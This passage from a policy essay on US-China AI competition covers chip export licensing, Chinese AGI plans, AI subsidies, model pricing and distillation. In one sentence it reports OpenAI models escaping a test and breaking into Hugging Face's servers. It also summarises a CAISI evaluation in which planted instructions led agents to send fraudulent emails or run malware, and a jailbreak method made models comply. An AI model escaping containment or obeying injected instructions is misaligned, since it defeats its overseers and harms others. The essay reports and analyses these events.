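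Washington responded late in 2025 by agreeing to sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip. In January 2026 BIS replaced near-automatic refusal with case-by-case review. Sellers had to show that exports would not leave American customers short, that the Chinese buyers screened their own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Three people told The Information, in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to speed up the approvals.

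The scale of chip licensing for China became public on November 19, 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records that the government normally keeps secret. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. By Somala and Bye's figures, Huawei's 2026 output is equivalent to about 750,000 of Nvidia's H100s. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and the AMD chips on the list are broadly comparable. If companies had shipped everything BIS approved, China would have gained more computing power than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

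Most of the chips probably never arrived. The records, dated May 11, are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). This time China was rationing imports. When ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August, they needed Chinese import licences, and most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

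Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the third quarter. At an illustrative price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved. The company has now stopped shipping them and includes no such sales in its forecasts, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Interim chief executive Colette Kress announced this on November 17, five days after Jensen Huang's sudden resignation, reported in PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026).

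The same week, the government also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent American chips in data centres outside China, such as those in Malaysia. Under a rule in force since November 19, exporters need a licence to send chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned. The rule restores some of the worldwide licensing that the administration had scrapped with the diffusion rule. It could also apply to the H200s that China wanted its companies to keep abroad.

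The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and directing its release. Agencies rarely say publicly that others wrote their rules, so the wording may reflect a split between officials who wanted to sell chips and those who wanted to withhold them. Rendall and colleagues had already taken the H200 decision as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing.

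### Who promoted the race story, and why?

Huang's lobbying is one case of a broader pattern. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues, traces how the American technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to seek export controls, military contracts and looser regulation. Transformer's popular account of the study draws on newspaper advertisements, industry papers, testimony to Congress, company submissions to government and funding records. The method is historical, comparing what people said about China with what they wanted from Washington and what they later received.

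Groups that promoted competition with China wanted very different things. Palantir and Scale AI warned of China while seeking a bigger Pentagon budget for AI, and both won large contracts. Researchers and foundations worried about AGI favoured restricting chip exports, while Nvidia and its allies in the Trump administration argued for allowing them. Investors cited competition with China to oppose regulation. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI".

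Ó hÉigeartaigh goes further and says that people and organisations associated with the United States constructed and promoted almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. In an earlier essay, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he called the idea of a US-China race for global dominance a "fiction" because a race needs at least two competitors trying to win. A review of writing on an "AI cold war" by He and Heeks gives governments a larger part. It finds that officials and policy pundits shaped the story by treating AI as a matter of national security, but it also records the criticism that the story serves technology firms and defence contractors.

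The popular account of the study, published in Transformer, is not independent confirmation of its findings. Shakeel Hashim, who co-wrote the study, edits Transformer, and another co-author wrote the article. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded some of the research centres that, according to the article, helped shape Biden's chip controls.

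Evidence of this kind can show who used the argument and who benefited, but it is much weaker on whether the argument changed a decision. For example, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how risky their use was. The China campaign may have helped create pressure for a veto, or Newsom may have vetoed the bill anyway. A history that focuses on successful lobbyists can also miss those who invoked China and failed.

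Defenders of a hard line reply that the danger is real, regardless of who profits from warnings about it. AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* reports testimony that Chinese actors have stolen American trade secrets and copied leading models by distillation, training a model on a stronger one's outputs. The same witness said that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI. If true, these charges would justify better security and perhaps export controls, whatever the motives of defence contractors.

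Technology theft does not establish that China is racing to AGI. A country might steal technology to make money or equip its army without believing that the first to reach AGI will rule the world. Asia Society takes roughly this position, accepting that the competition and its risks are real but questioning the idea of a decisive race. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense only if there is such a race, whereas protection against theft is worthwhile either way.

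### The race argument and safety rules

Opponents of AI regulation have cited competition with China as a reason against it since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had misused Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technology such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Senator Ted Cruz told an Axios event in 2025 that beating China should come before regulating AI. In 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent replied that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard.

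Others have used the rivalry to defend some rules. In his farewell address, Biden called for both safeguards and American leadership. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who asked the Senate in 2025 for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". The security argument for checks before release is stronger. If a model could help a foreign military or its hackers, the government has a reason to examine it before anyone in the world can use it.

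In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice.

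Competition with China affected domestic AI policy indirectly. The US government had spent years developing export controls to restrain a rival. It could now apply them to an American company, because a model on public sale reaches customers abroad. Its official policy was still to deregulate. It is unclear how much China figured in the June decisions. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

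### How much does China explain?

The usual explanation for the battle over chips is great-power rivalry, which Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) call the "external account." It best explains the US chip controls of October 2022. Those controls singled out China, and the administration seemed willing to accept some harm to American industry for the sake of security, as Steinfeld notes. Biden's officials later expressed the same concern about China to Axios reporters in private. Comparison with other countries is of limited help. Japan and the Netherlands restricted chipmaking tools in 2023, but only after negotiations with Washington, so it is hard to tell from their rules what they would have done on their own.

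Competition with China explains deregulation less well. Zuckerberg was resisting rules that Congress was considering because of a privacy scandal unrelated to China. A boom in data centres would also put pressure on a government to speed up permits, even without a rival. American companies demanded these policies, though competition with China may have made them more urgent or easier to justify.

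The H200 sales remain the hardest case because Kessler's reported pressure on his staff is equally consistent with a sincere plan to make Chinese developers dependent on American chips, a favour to Nvidia, or a trade bargain with Beijing. Democrats, who take control of both houses of Congress in January, are already investigating the sales and licensing, according to MLex's *US scrutiny of Nvidia AI chip exports to continue despite Huang's resignation*. Their subpoenas could produce the emails and memos in which officials explained their reasons to one another.

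## Is China pursuing the same goal as the United States?

The American case for withholding chips from China is strongest if China is trying to build AGI first. China's published plans set dates for building a large AI industry and for getting most of the country to use AI, but not for reaching AGI. Several Chinese company leaders talk of building AGI, as their American counterparts do. But there is little public evidence so far that the Chinese government is racing towards AGI, let alone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

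### Targets and dates

The State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017) was partly a response to foreign competition. It describes AI as a new focus of that competition and calls for a Chinese "first-mover advantage". Its opening pages also give domestic reasons, including slower economic growth, an ageing population and environmental pressure.

The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), known as "AI Plus", concentrates on use. It covers six fields, from scientific research and industry to government and foreign cooperation, with instructions on matters as specific as crop breeding and elder care. The two documents set these targets:

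| Year | Target | Document |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the world's advanced level; core AI industry above 150 billion yuan | 2017 plan |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in theory, some world-leading technologies; core industry above 400 billion yuan | 2017 plan |
| 2027 | AI agents and smart devices above 70% adoption | AI Plus |
| 2030 | World's primary AI innovation centre; core industry above 1 trillion yuan | 2017 plan |
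| 2030 | AI agents and smart devices above 90% adoption | AI Plus |
| 2035 | An "intelligent economy" and "smart society" throughout China | AI Plus |

The adoption targets may be easier to reach than they look. They cover smart devices, including phones, cars and home appliances, as well as AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own. The State Council did not say what the 70% target is a percentage of, so ordinary phone upgrades could account for much of the progress. None of the AI Plus targets concerns AGI. The policy's passage on models supports research into several technical approaches and new model designs.

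China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which the legislature adopted in March 2026, guides policy until 2030. After encouraging work on agents, robots and other technologies, it briefly states that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. Trivium, a consultancy, suggests that the cautious verb "explore" reflects doubt in Beijing that scaling, meaning training ever larger models with ever more compute, is the only route to AGI. Many of the plan's passages on developing AI repeat AI Plus almost word for word, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*.

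### Does the Chinese phrase mean AGI?

The phrase in the plan, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is ambiguous because *tongyong* can mean "general", as in AGI, but also "general-purpose" or "common". The 2017 plan lists the same phrase among its research topics, and the DigiChina project translated it there as "common AI". The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* translates it as "general artificial intelligence" and treats it as the start of a policy that gradually made AGI an explicit goal. In the LessWrong forum discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, one participant prefers "general-purpose", and another points out that the 2026 reference takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document.

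Local policy makes it more plausible that the 2026 plan refers to AGI. In 2023 the city of Beijing published measures for "exploring new paths" to general AI, nearly the same wording as the plan's. In 2020 it had backed an institute whose task was to build agents with the core mental abilities of a person. But the city's measures favoured robots and systems modelled on the brain. If the national planners had the same programme in mind, they were endorsing a broad search for ways to build AGI rather than trying to overtake the largest American models.

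### The case for diffusion

Many analysts think the Chinese government's real priority is diffusion, the spread of AI into ordinary use across the economy. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati identified diffusion and technological self-reliance as themes of the Five-Year Plan before it was adopted.

Chinese companies' spending fits this view. Alibaba plans to invest less each year than a quarter of what Microsoft spent in 2025. But low spending is weak evidence of low ambition, because the shortage of chips limits how much Chinese companies can spend on data centres.

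In 2025, China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips even though Chinese developers were short of compute. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought the first country to build it would dominate the world, would have had strong reason to allow the purchases. The ban makes more sense if officials expect a long competition, in which a secure chip supply matters more than the next few models.

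There is also no public sign that the state has gathered the country's compute into one project, as a crash programme would probably require. AI Plus describes a national network of computing hubs and affordable cloud services for all users. China has few very large data centres, and Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek still build competing models.

The fear of falling behind, which drives a race, also seems to have eased in China. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun as recalling that five years ago Chinese science policymakers still worried about being too far behind the United States. Many researchers noticed a more confident tone in the new plan. But governments project confidence to their own citizens, so the plan's tone is only a hint of what officials think.

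### The case that China wants AGI

The Jamestown Foundation argues that the Communist Party is pursuing both diffusion and AGI, because widespread use brings in money and public support while advanced research opens the way to AGI. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi Jinping urged the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. That month, Shanghai announced a programme with five branches of AGI research. The Chinese Academy of Sciences had set up an AGI software centre in 2024.

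These programmes named AGI, but some of Jamestown's other evidence is weaker. It includes a ministry's call to coordinate "general large models" with models for particular industries, where "general" may mean only that a model is not specialised. Jamestown also cites a competition in Wuhu, Anhui province, in which more than 300 teams competed and winners could receive provincial subsidies. The contest was for applications of general AI, so it is closer to spreading the use of AI than to a Manhattan Project to build AGI.

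Company leaders provide more direct evidence. Wu Yongming, who runs Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, though Wu is an exception. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu has the same commercial reason as an American executive to make ambitious promises.

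The leading companies in the two countries have similar aims, though the American ones have far more compute. The two governments' aims may also be closer than talk of a race suggests. The American Manhattan Project for AGI was only a recommendation to Congress, and David Sacks in the United States and officials in China each want their own country's technology to be widely used abroad.

A secret AGI project would not appear in a public plan, so public plans cannot rule one out. They are still good evidence of what most officials are working on because, as a participant in the same LessWrong discussion notes, the top priorities of a five-year plan usually affect promotions. The government could hide a small research project, but one large enough to compete with the leading American companies would need a big share of China's scarce chips, and outsiders would probably notice if Alibaba and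 Tencent suddenly had to do without them.

### How American controls changed China's chip policy

China wanted its own advanced chips before the United States restricted sales. The State Council listed high-end chips among the country's weaknesses in 2017, five years before the October 2022 controls. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that official ambitions in high technology go back decades.

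U.S. export controls made technological self-reliance more urgent for China. In April 2025, the month the Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, Xi called for AI hardware and software that China could control itself. The AI Plus initiative added support for AI chips and the software that runs on them. The 2026 plan devotes one of its eighteen parts to technological self-reliance and calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve it.

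The controls also helped Chinese chipmakers find customers. As long as Alibaba and Tencent could buy Nvidia's best chips, they had little reason to accept Huawei's slower ones and adapt their software to them. Once they could no longer buy those Nvidia chips, switching to Huawei's became worthwhile. Large orders help pay for the next generation of chips, and customers' engineers find faults that laboratory tests would miss.

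Without the controls, the government would probably still have backed a domestic chip industry, but Chinese companies would have bought more from Nvidia and less from Huawei. Their models would have had more compute, and China would have depended more on the United States. Perry World House's view that Beijing always meant to build its own industry is therefore compatible with the view of economists in the Kent Clark Center poll that the controls would help that industry grow. How much faster the industry has grown because of the controls is unknown, since no comparable country kept its access to American chips.

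In 2025 China banned purchases of Nvidia chips that Washington was again willing to sell, so its drive for self-reliance no longer depended on a shortage. Fear of another cutoff better explains the ban, and US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's talk of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology must have strengthened that fear.

### A change of tone in November 2026

On November 3, 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers will have to strengthen risk management and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. To ease the burden on companies, Wang offered transition periods and regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under supervision with more room for error.

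The government had already promised an AI law. In May, the State Council included comprehensive AI legislation in its work plan, according to 法治日报's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), though the legislature's own plan set no date for debating it. In July, the planning agency promised to speed up the law, according to 钛媒体's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. China still had no unified national AI law when Wang spoke, according to Caixin's (财新网) *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), and relied on narrower rules instead.

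A more surprising statement appeared on November 16 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, published under the byline Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", a runaway growth in AI's abilities, AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, though some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" to mean a looser "intelligence burst".

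Official publications had been moving in this direction for months. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, discussed loss of control in July, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face. It attributed the fear to experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and included the views of a sceptic, Yann LeCun. Nicolas Miailhe, who works on AI governance, told 张 (2026) in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* that the new AI safety framework China published in September names loss of control as a risk. The same month, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described. The November essay went further because it stated the danger directly and appeared in the journal itself. *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*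 (求是网, 2026) repeated the passage on *Qiushi*'s website eleven days later.

The essay is weaker evidence of a change in policy. jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. It does not call for slowing down, and its warning about survival is one sentence in a long paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons. 青原 accuses "certain countries" of splitting the AI supply chain with export controls, and proposes that cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. The argument suits Chinese diplomacy, which presents China as willing to cooperate and the United States as the obstacle.

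Some Americans expect an intelligence explosion, and so think that a lead of a few months would be decisive. If Chinese officials came to share this belief, they might race for fear that the United States would get there first, or slow down for fear of losing control of AI.

### What would show that China had begun to race?

Among the clearest signs that China was pursuing the same goal as the United States would be officials dropping their limits on chip imports and telling companies to buy every Nvidia chip that Washington would license. That would put speed ahead of self-reliance. Stronger evidence still would be the state taking chips from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei and giving them to a single developer, whose data centre might be visible in satellite photographs like those of Horinger. A national target for AGI, with a date and a budget, would also be a marked change from plans with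 targets for smart devices. So would exempting the most advanced models from the coming AI law, especially if officials justified it by pointing to American progress.

Other changes would be easier to misread. Chinese developers might stop releasing their best models openly to keep them from the Americans, or to charge more for them. Spending might rise because the government feared American AGI, or because companies could get enough chips. Timing would help separate these explanations. A surge in state spending within weeks of an American breakthrough would look like a race, but a surge after a jump in SMIC's chip output would look more like ordinary investment.

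## What does it change when a rival's AI is subsidised and cheap?

Chinese planners want AI to spread through the economy and abroad, and low prices help with both. China and the United States both subsidise AI. Subsidies probably explain only a small part of why Chinese models cost less to use than American ones, though American critics often attribute the low prices to state support. If a rival's low prices come mainly from engineering or thin profits, a government that only matches its subsidies will still face a cheaper competitor.

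### Support on both sides

A subsidy is government help that gives a company or its customers something for less than the market price. It can be a grant, a tax break, cheap electricity, or an investment on terms no private investor would accept. An ordinary government contract is a subsidy only if the government overpays.

Local governments provide much of China's support for AI. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from a US think tank, describes provinces and cities competing to build their own AI industries. Many issue compute vouchers, which start-ups can spend at data centres to train or run models. At least 17 city governments had pledged vouchers by 2024, typically worth $140,000 to $280,000, according to OODA Loop's summary of a Financial Times report.

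Newer schemes subsidise the use of finished models. In July 2026 Beijing E-Town, an industrial district, opened a platform where local companies buy model services at a bulk discount and receive subsidies of up to 65% on top, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing E-Town Launches Real-Time Subsidy Platform for Model Vouchers* (2026). The consultancy Sinolytics found that six Chinese districts had launched subsidies for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, within one week, offering up to 20 million yuan (nearly $3 million) per recipient. Qingdao's package for the AI industry offers up to 6 million yuan for industrial parks and up to 1 million for metaverse projects, according to China Daily's *Qingdao unveils robust support policies for AI industry*.

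China also subsidises AI through electricity. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that some provinces had cut power bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips. China has put many data centres in its western provinces, where power is cheaper, to serve companies on the east coast. Some run at only 20–30% of capacity, as Tom's Hardware's *China subsidizes AI computing for small domestic companies* reports, so a voucher that brings in a customer may cost a city little. Capacity can sit idle during a shortage of compute because developers of leading models need the best chips in a few large clusters.

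Chipmakers receive larger sums. The third phase of China's national chip fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, in 2024. Brookings researcher Kyle Chan told a House committee that the government also supports companies that make chipmaking tools (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an official notice inviting companies to apply for subsidies to develop 22 computing technologies. The city of Beijing has also proposed helping local firms buy Chinese-made processors but did not disclose how much it would spend, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*.

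There is no reliable total for the subsidies. Cities announce the most that a company can receive and seldom report what they paid. National funds invest in local ones, so adding them together counts some money twice. The largest headline figure is $138 billion, which Chan gives for a new national venture capital fund with robotics as a key target. But the government expects to take about twenty years to reach that sum, much of the money will come from local governments and private investors, and the fund will receive shares in the companies it funds.

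The vouchers are small by comparison. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 17 cities issued 100. Together they would be worth between $240 million and $480 million, less than 1% of what Alibaba alone plans to invest in AI over three years.

The United States gives much of its support through the tax system. The CHIPS and Science Act set aside $39 billion for chip factories and added a 25% tax credit, which Congress later raised to 35%. In 2025 Congress also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from taxable profits in the first year. At the federal rate of 21%, a company that buys $1 billion of servers can cut that year's tax bill by $210 million. It gives up the deductions it would have taken in later years, so most of the tax is delayed rather than avoided, but the delay is valuable to companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The Energy Department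 has offered federal land at four sites for data centres and power plants. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies. Washington also offers export finance under a programme to sell American AI abroad.

Competition between the United States and China explains some of this support better than the rest. The city of Beijing introduced its processor subsidy to speed up the supply of "controllable" computing, a goal that makes sense mainly as protection against a foreign cutoff. The OpenClaw subsidies look more like competition between Chinese districts, whose officials would want more AI companies even without an American rival. Sinolytics says that districts are starting to treat the amount of compute they consume as a measure of performance, which lets companies bargain with several districts at once.

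### How much of a low price can a subsidy explain?

Suppose a Chinese company spends $1.00 to process a million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, and $0.60 of that goes on compute. If a voucher pays for half the compute, the company's cost falls to $0.70. If it sells at cost and an American rival charges $4.00, the price gap is $3.30, and the subsidy accounts for $0.30 of it, or about 9%. Even if the state paid for all the compute, the subsidy would account for only $0.60 of a $3.60 gap, or about 17%.

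The answer changes with the competitor:

| Rival's price | Gap from the subsidised price of $0.70 | Share the subsidy explains |
|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $3.30 | 9% |
| $2.00 | $1.30 | 23% |
| $1.20 | $0.50 | 60% |

A Chinese subsidy matters little to a company selling an expensive American model, but a lot to one renting out an American open-weight model at close to cost.

This calculation leaves out state support for training. State money that pays for researchers or failed experiments does not show up in the cost of processing a token, and a company backed by a state fund that does not need quick returns can sell at a loss for years. Some prices that seem to leave a thin margin may therefore be subsidised. But many Chinese subsidies never reach foreign customers. E-Town's vouchers are only for companies in E-Town. A German firm that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers pays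 for its own chips and electricity, so cheap power in Inner Mongolia does not lower its running costs.

Efficient design better explains much of the gap. Chan says Chinese developers rely heavily on an architecture called mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses roughly 32 billion at a time. Developers also store parameters less precisely. Cutting each one from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a trillion-parameter model from 2,000 gigabytes to 500, so it fits on fewer chips. Some research has found, however, that very low precision makes models worse. American companies use the same methods, but Chinese companies depend on them more because they have less compute and capital, partly as a result of American chip controls.

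Open weights also push prices down. Any cloud company can offer an open-weight model, so a seller who charges far more than the model costs to run will lose customers to another. Only a closed model's developer and its chosen partners can sell it, and the price must also help pay for research and training. In autumn 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.42 per million output tokens for V3.2-Exp, while OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5. That difference is too large for any plausible voucher to explain.

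Prices per token can mislead, however, because some models use many more tokens than others to do the same job. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, compared the cost of whole tasks in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). It found that OpenAI's small GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. Chinese models were much cheaper than the strongest American ones, but not always cheaper than an American model good enough for the task.

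### Who uses Chinese models abroad?

The usual evidence of uptake is the number of downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chan reported in April 2026 that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads there, and that Alibaba's Qwen family had become more popular than Meta's Llama, once the standard choice. But downloads don't measure use directly, because a bank could download a model once and run it for millions of customers, while a programmer's automated test might download the same model every night. The count also misses people who use a model through a website or cloud service.

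A count of derivative models, which other developers make by adapting an existing one, is somewhat better evidence because adaptation takes work. Chan also found that derivatives of Chinese models had outpaced those of American models, but many derivatives are experiments that nobody uses again.

Traffic is a closer measure of real use. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, published a study with Andreessen Horowitz in December 2025. Over about a year, Chinese open-weight models processed an average of 13% of the tokens on the service, and nearly 30% in some weeks. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and care about price, so they are probably more likely than the average company to use Chinese models. Large companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear in its figures.

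Brian Chesky, who runs Airbnb, said that the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a Chinese model, because it is fast, capable and inexpensive. By July 2026, prominent American developers were launching products based on Chinese open models, according to *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026).

Chinese models are popular, but Chan notes that American companies earn far more from theirs because most of the best American models are closed.

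### Dependence, censorship and security

American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* describes the fear behind many American policies. It warns that China could soon offer developing countries a complete AI stack and tie them to Chinese technical standards, while cheaper products from "heavily state-subsidized industry" push American companies out of foreign markets. The firm, co-founded by a former national security adviser to President Trump, cites this danger to argue for lighter regulation and fewer export controls. The paper gives no figures for the subsidies.

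A buyer's dependence on its supplier varies with what it buys. A Chinese cloud provider can cut off a customer or read its data. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back copies that customers have downloaded, but it can stop releasing new versions, and a model that nobody updates soon falls behind. Switching may be easy for a company that uses a model to summarise emails, and much harder for a ministry that has adapted one to its own language and records.

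CAISI's 2025 evaluation tested for censorship and security flaws as well as cost. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones and found that the DeepSeek models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. Running a model outside China does not necessarily remove such answers, because developers can train them into the weights.

The security results were worse. CAISI had the models act as agents and hid malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow those instructions, and some sent fraudulent emails or ran malware in the simulation. When testers used a common method for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

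In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious weaknesses 19% of the time in ordinary tests, but 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not conclude that this was deliberate. Training the model to treat certain subjects as dangerous could have had this side effect without DeepSeek noticing.

These results justify careful testing before a hospital or an army lets a DeepSeek model act on its behalf. They are weaker evidence about Chinese AI in general, because CAISI's report covered only one company's models, which are now more than a year old. CAISI also belongs to the department that promotes American AI exports, but the differences are so large that bias is unlikely to explain them all.

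Several governments restricted DeepSeek without waiting for tests. Within weeks of R1's release in January 2025, the US Navy told its personnel not to use it, and Texas, Taiwan and Australia banned it from government devices. These bans mainly address the risk that officials will send confidential information to servers in China. They do little to stop a contractor from building a Chinese open-weight model into software those officials use, since the model could run on US servers under another name.

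### The dispute over distillation

American officials also say Chinese models are cheap because Chinese companies copied American ones. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Once trained, the student runs without the teacher. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train a Qwen model. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, 5,000 answers would have cost $1,500 if each was 5,000 tokens long.

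Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation had spread from universities into mainstream industry. The government encourages it as a way to make AI cheap enough for factories, but the documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models.

OpenAI and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of large-scale distillation early in 2026. The White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The State Department asked its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, as TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation* reports. China's embassy in Washington had already denied the accusations.

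The most detailed official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, published in September 2026 by three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the "core" of these companies' strategy. They also say DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained this way. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

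Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek used American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The models they list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. DeepSeek may have used these two for later versions, but neither could have contributed to the original R1, the model that first alarmed Washington, which came out in January 2025.

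American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July 2026. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and developers around the world use it. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing models, so a company can break its contract with them without committing a crime.

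The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. The same US official said Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one of several factors, including better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan takes a similar view, noting that American researchers recognise innovations in Chinese companies' published work. Distillation cannot account for methods such as Moonshot's way of handling very long texts with less memory, because a model's answers do not reveal how its developer built it. It could still account for much of a model's skill at mathematics or programming. Measuring its contribution would require training the same model with and without the American answers, and no Chinese company has published such a comparison for its best model.

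Distillation makes AI cheaper by lowering the cost of developing a model and by letting a small model do work that would otherwise need a larger, more expensive one. But a student model that relies on its teacher's answers has trouble surpassing it. The Shanghai researchers warned that too much distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs.

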